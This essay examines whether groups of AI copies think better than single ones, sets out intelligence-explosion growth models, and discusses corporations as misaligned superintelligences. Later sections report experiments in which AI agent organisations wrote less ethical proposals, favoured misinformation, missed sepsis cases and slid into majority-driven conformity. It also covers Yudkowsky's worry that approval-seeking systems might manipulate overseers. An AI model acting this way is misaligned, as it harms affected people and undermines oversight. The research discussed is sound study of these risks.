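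It is still unclear whether groups of copies think better than a single copy or only get through more thinking in the same time. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would need about 41 years to write the 130 billion tokens that went into the Navier–Stokes proof. If it could keep track of its work for that long, it might find the proof too. In that case, the group's only advantage would have been speed, because it did the same amount of thinking in four days. A test could give one agent, a hundred agents and 10,000 agents the same total number of tokens to solve an equally hard problem, but each attempt would cost millions of dollars and the single agent's attempt would take decades.

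## What the limits of groups imply for the speed of AI takeoff

How well minds combine affects both how much copies of a human-level AI would speed up takeoff and how likely human organisations would be to keep up with them.

### Limits that cut both ways

If minds combine effectively, humanity is already a very powerful collective, and one more human-level mind adds almost nothing to it. But millions of copies of an AI could then be superintelligent together, even if no copy were cleverer than a person.

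If groups don't think much better than their best member, those millions of copies would get through a great deal of work but have few ideas that one copy couldn't have had. Humanity's numbers would also be less of an advantage, so an AI that was qualitatively smarter than any person could outthink every human organisation.

| | Minds stack well | Minds stack badly |
|---|---|---|
| One human-level AI | Adds almost nothing to humanity | Adds one more researcher |
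| Millions of copies | Could be superintelligent by number alone | Do more work, with few better ideas |
| One AI better in kind than any person | Large organisations might compete with it | No organisation can match it |

People in this debate often accept a claim about human groups without accepting what it implies for groups of AI copies. Benthall, for example, thought a new AI would be less revolutionary because organisations are already superintelligent. Anyone who agrees that organisations are superintelligent should also expect a data centre full of human-level copies to be superintelligent, unless they can show that copies combine much worse than people do. Similarly, someone who thinks that ten thousand average physicists couldn't replace Einstein shouldn't expect ten thousand copies of an average physicist to do it, unless they can show that copies combine much better.

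The timing of takeoff also differs between the two cases. If groups can be much more capable than their members, progress could jump as soon as human-level AI is cheap enough to run in large numbers. If they can't, takeoff can't start until developers build an AI that is individually smarter than people. It could still be sudden then, because hiring more people wouldn't let an organisation match that AI.

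Automating AI research could enormously increase the number of researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers, while the leading AI companies now employ thousands. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

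### More researchers or faster ones

Economists often describe research with the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\varphi} L^{\lambda}.$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, which for AI means the quality of its software, $dA/dt$ is how fast it improves, and $L$ is the number of researchers. The exponent $\varphi$ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if they make further progress easier, and negative if researchers have used up the easy ideas. The parallelisation exponent $\lambda$ describes how adding researchers affects the rate of progress. It is 1 if doubling the researchers doubles the rate, and lower if they partly duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

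This is a looser test than stacking. A thousand researchers who each solve a different problem alone could have a $\lambda$ of 1 even if none of them had better ideas because of the others. The equation also doesn't account for discoveries that no number of ordinary researchers could make.

If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast, because $1000^{0.5} \approx 32$. But if the original researchers think a thousand times faster, they do nearly three years' work in a day. They still take every step in order and read each other's results before going on, so they lose no more of their effort to duplication than before. Their progress can therefore be up to a thousand times as fast, provided they never have to wait for anything other than their own thinking.

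A thousandfold increase in the number of AI copies is plausible. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more spending and more efficient software together multiply the effective computing power available for AI by about ten each year. If that continued and each copy needed no more computing power than it does now, a thousandfold increase would take about three years.

AIs would probably be both faster and more numerous than human researchers. By Chan and colleagues' conversion, a model that writes 100 tokens a second around the clock does 17 researcher-days of work each day. OpenAI's computers could therefore run about 1.2 million copies at 17 times human speed, instead of 20 million at human speed. If either group replaced 2,000 human researchers and $\lambda$ were still 0.5, the 20 million would speed up progress 100-fold and the 1.2 million about 400-fold, with the same computing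 power. The advantage of fewer, faster copies is larger when $\lambda$ is lower, because adding more researchers then helps less.

### Where the estimates of λ come from

Nobody has measured $\lambda$ well for AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses 0.75, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues assumed in their work on research productivity.

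They had to assume it because the history of technology doesn't easily reveal it. As a field grows, it has more researchers and fewer easy discoveries left, and either change could explain why each researcher achieves less. If we write $\beta$ for $1-\varphi$, the equation implies that in steady growth

$$\text{growth of technology} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \text{growth in the number of researchers}.$$

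MacAskill and Moorhouse use a $\lambda$ of 0.75 and a $\beta$ of 2.4. With these values, technology improves by 1.25 percent a year when the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year. A $\lambda$ of 1 and a $\beta$ of 3.2 give the same rate, so we can't tell from a record of steady growth which pair is right.

For AI software, Chan and colleagues averaged Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three subfields and got a $\lambda$ of 1.40 and a $\beta$ of 1.01. Taken literally, this $\lambda$ means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe because output in open-source software grows roughly as team size to the power of 0.5 or 0.6.

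Chan and colleagues suggest a likely reason for the high figure. Computing power grew rapidly in the same years, so the estimates may credit researchers with progress that came from having more chips. Ho and Whitfill also measured the number of researchers by counting people who had published papers, and that count depends on how one defines a field. Two other papers, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), assume that $\lambda$ is at most 1, which rules out such high values.

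A single exponent may be too simple. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's *New report*, one commenter guessed that teams of up to five people scale almost in proportion to their size, while groups of hundreds or more do far worse. The equation also has no upper limit, so it implies that a large enough workforce could reach any speed, whereas under Amdahl's law, steps that have to happen in order set a maximum. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested such equations only on growth of a few percent a year, and that the equations may fail with millions of extra researchers.

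### When better technology makes more researchers

In human research, $L$ depends mostly on population and budgets. Once AIs do all the research, it depends on $A$, because more efficient software lets the same computers run more copies. If the workforce grows in proportion to $A$, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1+\lambda-\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

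Progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, because each improvement then raises the growth rate, and slows down if $\lambda$ is smaller. An intelligence explosion therefore requires the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill's best estimates of $r$ for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the 90 percent ranges extend below 1.

With the averaged figures, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and find that after about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today. Progress that now takes a year would then take about five weeks.

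Worse stacking needn't prevent this. When growth is steady, the evidence fixes the ratio $r$ but not $\lambda$ itself. The table covers this case by keeping $r$ at Chan and colleagues' average and repeating their calculation for lower values of $\lambda$.

| λ | Progress with 1,000 times as many researchers | Months until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 15,800 times as fast | 17 |
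| 1.00 | 1,000 times as fast | 23 |
| 0.75 | 178 times as fast | 30 |
| 0.50 | 32 times as fast | 44 |

Cutting $\lambda$ from 1.40 to 0.50 shrinks the gain from a sudden influx of researchers about 500-fold, but delays the tenfold acceleration by only a little over two years. The delay is short because a lower $\lambda$ with the same $r$ means good ideas run out more slowly, which offsets much of the loss.

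If $\beta$ stays at 1.01 instead, a $\lambda$ of 0.75 makes each doubling take about 20 percent longer than the last, and there is no explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, which describe technology in general, give an $r$ of only 0.31. So the case for an explosion depends on ideas running out much more slowly in AI software than in technology as a whole. The evidence for that comes from a short period when computing power was growing fast.

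Chan and colleagues also give a reason why $r$ might be higher. They count a better AI as a larger number of researchers, but a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, the difficulty of combining researchers makes extra copies of an AI less valuable, but it also means that improving the AI would help more than the calculation assumes.

### Why organisations didn't set it off first

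Readers of Bostrom's book raised an objection similar to Benthall's argument. They said that if reaching a certain level of intelligence sets off an intelligence explosion, organisations that reached that level should already have set one off, because the usual arguments for an explosion don't depend on software.

The research equation offers a better reply than saying that organisations never reached the level, which depends on how one measures them. The equation contains no special level. Growth accelerates when better technology produces enough additional research. A company that discovers a better way of working doesn't get more employees or better brains as a result, whereas an AI company that improves its software gets more or better AI researchers on the same computers.

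Human history fits this explanation fairly well. For thousands of years, better farming fed more people, some of whom made further inventions, and population and technology both grew faster and faster. In the last two centuries, richer families began having fewer children, and economic growth in the richest countries settled at a few percent a year.

The objection does show that being more intelligent than any person isn't enough for an intelligence explosion. An AI that outperformed every human researcher but couldn't be improved without new chip factories would be in much the same position as a company. Whether one AI could get far ahead of its rivals is a separate question, since organisations have usually been able to copy each other's improvements.

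### Waiting for experiments

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas, which takes computing power as well as thought. Whitfill and Wu therefore replace $L$ with a function of two inputs:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\varphi} F(K, L)^{\lambda},$$

where $K$ is the computing power available for experiments and $\theta$ is a constant. The result depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Suppose it does so poorly, and $F$ is the harmonic mean of the two inputs:

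$$F = \frac{2}{1/K + 1/L}.$$

If $K$ and $L$ both start at 1, $F$ is also 1. Raising the amount of thinking, $L$, to 1,000 without adding computing power raises $F$ to just under 2. The limit is the same whether the extra thinking comes from faster thinkers or from more of them. But if thinking can easily replace experiments, $F$ has no such limit.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and they might get better at it. Training also currently takes three months or more in some cases, although developers can improve an existing model without starting again.

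*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models a different obstacle, which is that people always have to do some of the research tasks. Those tasks are like the serial part of a job in Amdahl's law. However fast AIs finish their share, progress has to wait for people to do theirs.

### Yudkowsky on time, numbers and waste

An earlier argument for a fast takeoff included most of the factors in the equation, but not the estimates. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much an AI would gain from thinking faster, having more minds and avoiding the inefficiencies of human civilisation.

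His case for speed starts from what separates the eleventh century from the twenty-first. Nobody could have invented jet planes at the same time as the internal combustion engine, because some discoveries have to come after others. He thought this explained why the chip-maker Intel hadn't hired twice as many researchers to bring out new generations of chips twice as fast. Computers are very good at long sequences. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks. A processor from 2013 could carry out a hundred times that many steps, one after another, in a day. (Each of those steps is far simpler than a remark, so this shows only how much room there is.)

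Yudkowsky accepted that fast thinkers may have to wait for slow equipment. Doubling the thinking speed of every astronomer would help little, because telescope time is scarce. But many laboratories close at night, which suggests that they are short of researchers' time rather than equipment. AIs that thought much faster than people would soon use up the spare equipment time, and equipment would then become the bottleneck. He expected an intelligence explosion to depend more on better algorithms than on faster hardware.

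He judged that science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. The world had far more scientists between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, but he saw no corresponding increase in progress. An extra decade seemed to help much more than extra people. He also cited Kasparov's win over the World Team, but later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum, which substantially weakened the evidence.

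The implications for AI depend on why science scales badly. If problems have become harder, or discoveries have to come in order, AIs will face the same difficulty. But some causes may be specific to people and their institutions. Older scientists may resist new theories until they retire. Universities may know how to produce PhDs but not good scientists. Yudkowsky also suggested a "hero theory", in which an organisation allows only a few people to be important and everyone else stops trying. This would explain why a start-up of ten people can seem as innovative as a company of ten thousand.

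He thought the human causes were the most plausible, though he admitted that the sociology of science wasn't his field. His evidence was a count of scientists and a rough impression of progress, which can't show whether people are getting in each other's way or running out of easy discoveries. Economists struggle to estimate $\lambda$ for the same reason. One reader thought harder problems were the more likely explanation, and pointed to thousands of physicists at CERN who spent 20 years on work that no small team could have done. The AI agents at Cursor also neglected hard problems, although they had no human concern for fame.

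Yudkowsky argues that an AI could compete with humanity using less computing power than all human brains combined, because humanity wastes much of its own. He crudely estimates the total at about $7 \times 10^{25}$ operations a second, assuming seven billion people, each with 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 100 signals a second. Much of this is wasted because most people aren't scientists, and few scientists work on any one problem. Scientists also sleep, many spend years learning what others already know, and they have to explain their ideas in words.

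If one person in 1,000 does research, one in 100 of those works on the relevant problem, and they spend a fifth of their hours on it, the total falls 500,000-fold, to $1.4 \times 10^{20}$. The best AI chips of 2023 could each do roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second, so 140,000 of them would match it. A signal between neurons isn't really equivalent to an operation on a chip, but Yudkowsky was probably right that an AI needn't match the whole of humanity to outdo the people working on a given problem.

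### Hanson on accumulated contents

Robin Hanson, who debated takeoff with Yudkowsky at length, thinks this way of measuring civilisation leaves out most of what makes it capable, which is its accumulated tools, methods, skills and countless small pieces of knowledge. Many people and firms each improve a few of these and trade them with everyone else. The few people who work on a problem therefore rely on a great deal that others have produced. In his view, a clever newcomer would gain more by trading with the rest of the world than by trying to replace it.

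This suggests that the whole economy would share in the takeoff. In Yudkowsky's description of the position, which Hanson did not confirm, AIs would at first do a small part of the world's thinking and gradually do more as they got cheaper. No single AI would ever do more than a tiny share of it. Growth could still become very fast by today's standards. Hanson had predicted that the world economy might eventually double every one to twelve months.

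The comparison between people and chimpanzees shows where the two disagree. People have been to the Moon and chimpanzees haven't. If that is mostly because people can talk and so pass on what they learn, it is weak evidence about how much a better brain helps. Yudkowsky took this possibility seriously. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that people have already crossed, an AI can't gain as much by crossing it again. But he suspected that people might be only 1 percent of the way past it. Minds that could copy complete skills to each other might gain much more, though he conceded that the first 1 percent could have been worth more than all the rest.

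Evidence from language models has since partly supported each side. The models became capable by learning from an enormous amount of text that people had accumulated, which fits Hanson's emphasis on contents. Rival models have also stayed close in capability. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that models anyone can download were four months behind the best closed ones.

Yet a single model now contains a large share of the written knowledge that used to be spread across millions of people, and its owner can copy all of it without trading with anyone. A short lead would also matter more if progress sped up. At ten times today's pace, a company's four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the current rate.

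### What the mathematical results of 2026 show

Mathematics is the best test so far of whether AI outdoes groups of people by thinking better, searching in parallel or thinking faster. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reported in December that AIs, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

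The Navier–Stokes proof used 10,000 agents, but their number may not have been decisive. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 other open problems, and *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the results to an internal frontier model.

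According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they roughly estimated at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. OpenAI reported completely solving 63 percent of the 372 problems and solving special cases of another 27 percent. Complete proofs in Lean accompanied 42 percent of all the results. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days.

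Chan and colleagues' conversion equates 1 to 20 million tokens with two to 40 days of one researcher's work. The model attempted about 4,000 problems and solved 372, so it failed roughly ten times for each success. If each failure used as many tokens as a success, each solution took the equivalent of between a month and just under two years of work. The conversion is rough, because it comes from different tasks and older models, and nobody knows how long people had spent on each problem. But 90 of the 372 solved problems were on a list of the 500 most important open problems, and mathematicians must have spent far more than two years on many of those.

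So the model seems to have succeeded with less thinking than people had already put in, which speed and numbers alone can't explain. Speed explains why a result took an afternoon instead of a month, and parallel work explains why hundreds of results arrived together, since a company can give each problem to a different copy. Several copies may also have worked on each problem at the same time. At 100 tokens a second, one copy writes only about a million tokens in three hours, so writing 20 million in that time would take nearly 20 copies.

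Part of the explanation is probably that the model had more knowledge than any one mathematician. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer said that a technique he had used a few times in unexpected places turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. A large group of mathematicians would also have known all the necessary techniques, but the person who knew the right one might never have looked at the right problem. One mind with the knowledge of a whole field doesn't have to match people to problems.

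This fits *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (August 2026), which sorted AI's results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. The October results went further. Only 21 percent were counterexamples, and the most striking result, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, introduced a new method and combined two existing ones.

The cost of earlier results is less clear. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens for ten results cost roughly $2,000. Simon Willison, in *1st August 2026* (2026), took this to mean $2,000 for each problem, and noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many failed attempts it had paid for.

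The hardest problems may still take far more thinking. OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure for the step towards the Riemann hypothesis, and Leech and colleagues infer that this step needed much more than three hours of computing. By the same conversion, the 130 billion tokens used for the Navier–Stokes proof amount to about a thousand years of one researcher's work.

The success of the Navier–Stokes effort fits the case for groups that James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas made in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. The October results are harder for them to explain, because a single agent produced most of them. They could reply that the agent had learned from generations of mathematicians. But then the society that mattered was the human one that wrote the training data, and further progress may not come from adding more agents.

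Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI. In 2013 Yudkowsky named it as a field limited only by how fast researchers think, and Lean can check a finished proof without an experiment. Research on AI itself depends on experiments and long training runs, and progress there is less complete. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. They conclude that the gains from automating AI research haven't reached the threshold for an explosion, but that the newest systems are probably getting close.

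## Why a superintelligent organisation would make value loading urgent

The speed of takeoff matters partly because it determines how long people have for value loading, the task of giving a powerful system good goals. But if people could combine into a superintelligent organisation, one might appear without any further progress in AI. Value loading would then be urgent however slow the takeoff.

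Nobody seems to have set out this argument in full, but one can reconstruct it from familiar claims:

1. If people can combine into something far more intelligent than any of them, a superintelligent organisation could exist without any advance in AI.
2. Its aims would come from its structure and incentives, and not only from what its members want.
3. Those aims might therefore differ from what its members, or humanity, want.
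4. An organisation that could outthink everyone else might achieve its aims even if people objected.
5. So people need to learn how to give such an organisation good aims before one exists, which means starting now.

An early LessWrong post, *The UFAI among us*, comes close to this. ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI, one whose goals conflict with people's.) It asks whether readers would be less afraid of an AI made of people, then says they probably belong to one already, because corporations fit the description. Its example is Joe, an Apple employee who wants more money for himself. If Joe had simply imposed his aims on Apple, it would give him its money. Instead, Apple acts as if its aim were to make more money for itself.

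Commenters replied that the money ultimately belongs to the shareholders, so Apple is only doing what its owners want. One commenter wrote that if its founders had wanted cheese, the company would want cheese too. This argument explains why companies pursue profit, but it doesn't show that they pursue everything their owners care about. A shareholder may want both a good pension and clean rivers, but only the pension depends on the share price.

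Bostrom gave a more extreme example of how a group's behaviour can depart from its members' wishes. In theory, a totalitarian state could survive even if every citizen hated it, as long as the citizens could not coordinate and anyone who revolted alone would suffer for it.

How a group combines its members' wishes can matter as much as the wishes themselves. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes each agent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes, and examines when a group can leave all its members better off by their own standards. It proves that this is impossible with only two outcomes but possible with three or more, and that averaging the members' probabilities can never achieve it. For example, two agents might each give 60 percent to a compromise, nearly 40 percent to their own favourite and almost nothing to the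 other's favourite. If the group averages these probabilities, each agent faces a 20 percent chance of the outcome it likes least. If the group instead multiplies them and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent, the compromise becomes almost certain and both agents gain.

### What restrains organisations made of people

The main reason to doubt that a human organisation would cause a catastrophe is that people would have to carry out its plans. The standard example of an AI with bad goals is a *paperclip maximiser*, which turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. Arbital points out that even a tobacco company consists of people who might balk at doing that. A board of directors could conceivably trap itself into pressing a button that destroyed everyone, but companies seldom act against the personal interests of all their directors, employees and shareholders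 at once.

Organisations also face rivals, governments, trading partners and public opinion, all of which involve people who think as fast and as well as their own staff. The law can punish individuals too. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the company might gain, but the people who arranged it would risk prison. The principal-agent problem therefore has a good side, because managers who put their own interests before the company's are unlikely to risk prison for its benefit.

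These restraints work best against harm that an organisation's own members can foresee and would suffer themselves. They work much less well when the harm falls on outsiders or takes decades to appear, as the history of tobacco shows. They might also weaken if one organisation became superintelligent, because rivals and regulators could no longer understand its plans.

However, one human organisation would find it hard to get that far ahead. A method that made groups of people much more intelligent would probably spread, as double-entry bookkeeping did, and both governments and companies could use it. So the weakest part of the argument, at least for organisations made of people, is the claim that one of them could get its way against everybody else.

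Unlike a human organisation, an organisation of AI copies would have members who don't fear prison, and its owner could keep secret any better way of combining them. Whether the copies would refuse to take part in something terrible would depend on how their developers had trained them.

### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Members can refuse to cause harm only if they recognise it. Yudkowsky raised this problem in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Under that proposal, workers who each work for one day pass questions to one another, and none of them sees the whole task. He called such a system a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after Searle's Chinese room.

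The man in Searle's room doesn't understand Chinese, even if the room as a whole does. Yudkowsky added that if the room ordered from a restaurant, the man also couldn't express his own taste in food, because he wouldn't know he was ordering. Similarly, kind and honest people could carry out every step of a harmful computer program by hand without understanding what it does. Letting them change steps wouldn't help much, because they wouldn't know which changes would improve the outcome.

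This shows that an organisation with good members can go wrong, but not that it is likely to, because the harmful program must have a source.

Christiano replied that a system with good parts can behave badly, but that "unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens". He attributed it to specific *optimisation pressures*, meaning processes that search for whatever scores best by some measure and so favour harmful actions if they score well. He hoped to build weak agents without such pressures, combine them without introducing any, and repeat the process with the stronger system.

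Yudkowsky gave an example of a pressure that could ruin this plan. Suppose a large group of people with limited understanding in effect searches for whatever wins their approval. If the search becomes much cleverer than they are, the easiest way to win their approval may be to manipulate them. Christiano accepted that his method works only if the group can become more capable without doing anything like this.

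Competing companies can hardly avoid such pressures. A product that sells well stays on the market whether or not it is good for customers. If one company gives up a profitable but harmful practice, another may take its business. Christiano's reply is therefore more convincing for a project that one developer controls than for companies in a market.

The danger of a superintelligent organisation depends on how its members' minds combine, as well as on how capable it is. If it improves only through reasoning that some members can follow, those members can object when the reasoning leads somewhere bad. They lose that check if it improves by running procedures that none of them understands.

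### Whether corporations are already misaligned superintelligences

Some writers think that corporations are already the dangerous superintelligence. The science fiction writer Charlie Stross has called them "slow AIs", and O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* compares them to paperclip maximisers with orders to increase profits. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* suggests how such a system could seem safe for a long time. For most of their history, companies made money largely by inventing things that improved people's lives, so profit was close to human welfare without being the same thing. Once companies had enough power to reshape the world to suit themselves, profit and welfare could diverge.

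The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the best-known version of the case in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He started from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and covers the whole planet with strawberry fields. Such an AI would be brilliant at solving problems but would lack what Chiang called insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. Chiang thought that corporations lack it too. The people who run them are presumably capable of insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He concluded that technologists who fear superintelligence have imagined an AI that behaves like their own companies.

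In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepted much of the comparison. Everyone at Facebook knows that other people enjoy meaningful relationships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander expected that a future AI would likewise understand human values without caring about them. This is also a good answer to Chiang's point about insight, because an AI could realise that nobody wants a planet of strawberries and still grow them.

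Alexander rejected the use of the comparison to dismiss the danger from AI. Fusion power plants resemble stars, but nobody concludes that stars are the real power plants and that people will never build any others. He also noted that Bostrom and Yudkowsky raised the worry before Silicon Valley took it up, so it can't simply be a description of Silicon Valley.

Several of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism and wasn't trying to show that AI is safe. They are mostly right, but Chiang did write that people needn't worry about Google's DeepMind research division. Comparing corporations to AI can't support that claim and, if anything, is evidence against it. Chiang remarked that society has failed to teach corporations ethics even though people run them, which gives us little reason to expect success with machines.

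Arbital warns of two mistakes people make when they call corporations superintelligences. They may infer that a superintelligence would be no more dangerous than a corporation, although it could think far faster, improve itself and lack the scruples of a human staff. Or they may call corporations "the real danger" without first showing that superintelligent AI is harmless or unlikely. In the comments on *The UFAI among us*, Yudkowsky complained that people who describe corporations this way rarely say the same of governments and religions.

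The political scientist Henry Farrell did extend the comparison to governments, but without treating any of these systems as intelligent. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, discussed a popular cartoon that shows a language model as a shoggoth behind a smiling mask. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, slaves who rebelled against their creators. Drawing on an idea of the statistician Cosma Shalizi, Farrell argued that markets, bureaucracies and democracies are shoggoths too. They process more knowledge than any person could grasp. For example, a carmaker can buy batteries without knowing how anyone mines lithium, because it only needs to know the price. These systems can also ruin people's lives without anyone intending it.

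In Farrell's view, the great transformation that people fear from AI began about two centuries ago, with industrial capitalism. He thought language models were another system of this kind, and no more likely to rebel than markets.

Farrell's account shows that a system can have harmful tendencies without being superintelligent, or even being an agent. That is a good reason to work on better institutions now, but it weakens the case for special urgency, since people have long lived with markets and bureaucracies and have regulated them with some success. That record is reassuring about AI only if AI has the same limits as they do. Farrell's claim that language models aren't intelligent was easier to defend in 2023 than it is after AI's mathematical results of 2026.

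### An AI consultancy with fewer scruples

Researchers can directly test whether a model still behaves well in a group by giving the same task to one copy and to several copies working together. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic did this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics.

In ten of the tasks, the agents had to write a consultant's proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US regulators had taken action against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted to grow and increase its margins, which the lender Countrywide Financial had done through discriminatory lending. The groups had managers, specialists and interns, who emailed each other. The researchers gave the single agent a list of the same roles and told it to simulate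 a discussion among them.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups' proposals were better for business but less ethical than the single agents'. An AI judge scored the proposals for ethics from 1 to 7, using criteria adapted from Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average, partly because they refused more often and refusals scored full marks. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals, without knowing which came from groups, also found the groups' less ethical. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the groups' proposals 0.38 on average and the single agents' 0.72.

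In the other two tasks, agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories tended to attract more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The groups' programs got more views by recommending more misinformation, and saved money by missing more cases of sepsis.

The records of the agents' work suggest two reasons. First, managers split each task into parts, and an agent that only had to search the web or project revenues usually didn't consider ethics, while agents with a broader role often did. This is a mild form of the Chinese Room Bureaucracy. Second, some agents saw the problem but failed to change the outcome. When they raised concerns by email, the others ignored them and later stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent asked a colleague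 to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced program, but approved the strategy without comment.

Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with three to 16 agents and different structures, and the gap didn't depend strongly on the number of agents or the structure. Adding more review alone didn't close it. The choice of model mattered much more. The table shows how much higher or lower groups scored than single agents, on scales from 0 to 1.

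| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News articles | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Sepsis | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and groups almost vanished on two of the three kinds of task, so better training of individual models can carry over to groups. On the third, the news task, single agents and groups both became more ethical, but the gap stayed the same.

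The groups' business advantage disappeared along with the ethics gap. This suggests that the older groups did better mainly because they were willing to propose things a single agent wouldn't, and not because they thought better together. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence of stacking than it appears from the business scores.

The result also held less well for OpenAI's models, which showed a gap in only a few scenarios. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a group, and GPT-5-mini often couldn't follow instructions such as using the required email format.

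*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that alignment "does not compose", but acknowledges that no such study has first shown its agents to be perfectly aligned. A model that behaves ethically only when the ethical issue is obvious already has a fault, and dividing up the task may only expose it. The practical result is the same for anyone deploying a group of agents, but the remedy may be to train better agents rather than to reorganise the group.

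### Agents that follow the majority

Groups can also drift away from their members' views without any manager or division of labour. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave groups of AI agents a choice between two opinions. The researchers repeatedly picked one agent at random, told it all the others' current opinions and asked which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no instructions to agree.

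Let $m$ be the share of the group that supports the first opinion minus the share that supports the second, so that it runs from −1 to 1. In tests of nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent would choose the first opinion closely followed

$$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left\{1 + \tanh[\beta(m+h)]\right\}.$$

Here $h$ measures the agent's own preference, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent responds to that preference and the majority's view combined. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field.

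Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and $h$ is 0.1. An agent that sees an even split chooses the first opinion about 60 percent of the time. If 51 such agents voted independently, the first opinion would win more than nine times in ten. But an agent that sees 90 percent of the group supporting the second opinion chooses the first only about 6 percent of the time. A large group that starts with this 90 percent majority will settle with about 96 percent supporting the second opinion, which its members would otherwise reject.

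The trap disappears if the agents' own preference is strong enough. With a $\beta$ of 2, avoiding it would require them to choose the first opinion at least 74 percent of the time when the group is evenly split. For more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, the preference of Google's Gemma 3 27B was too weak to rule out the trap. The same was true of 60 percent of the pairs for Gemini and 30 percent for ChatGPT.

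A minority of agents that never change their position can push a group into the trap. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 such agents to a group of 50 that was choosing whether to classify people by self-identified gender or by biological sex. The group switched sides and kept its new position after the 35 left. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

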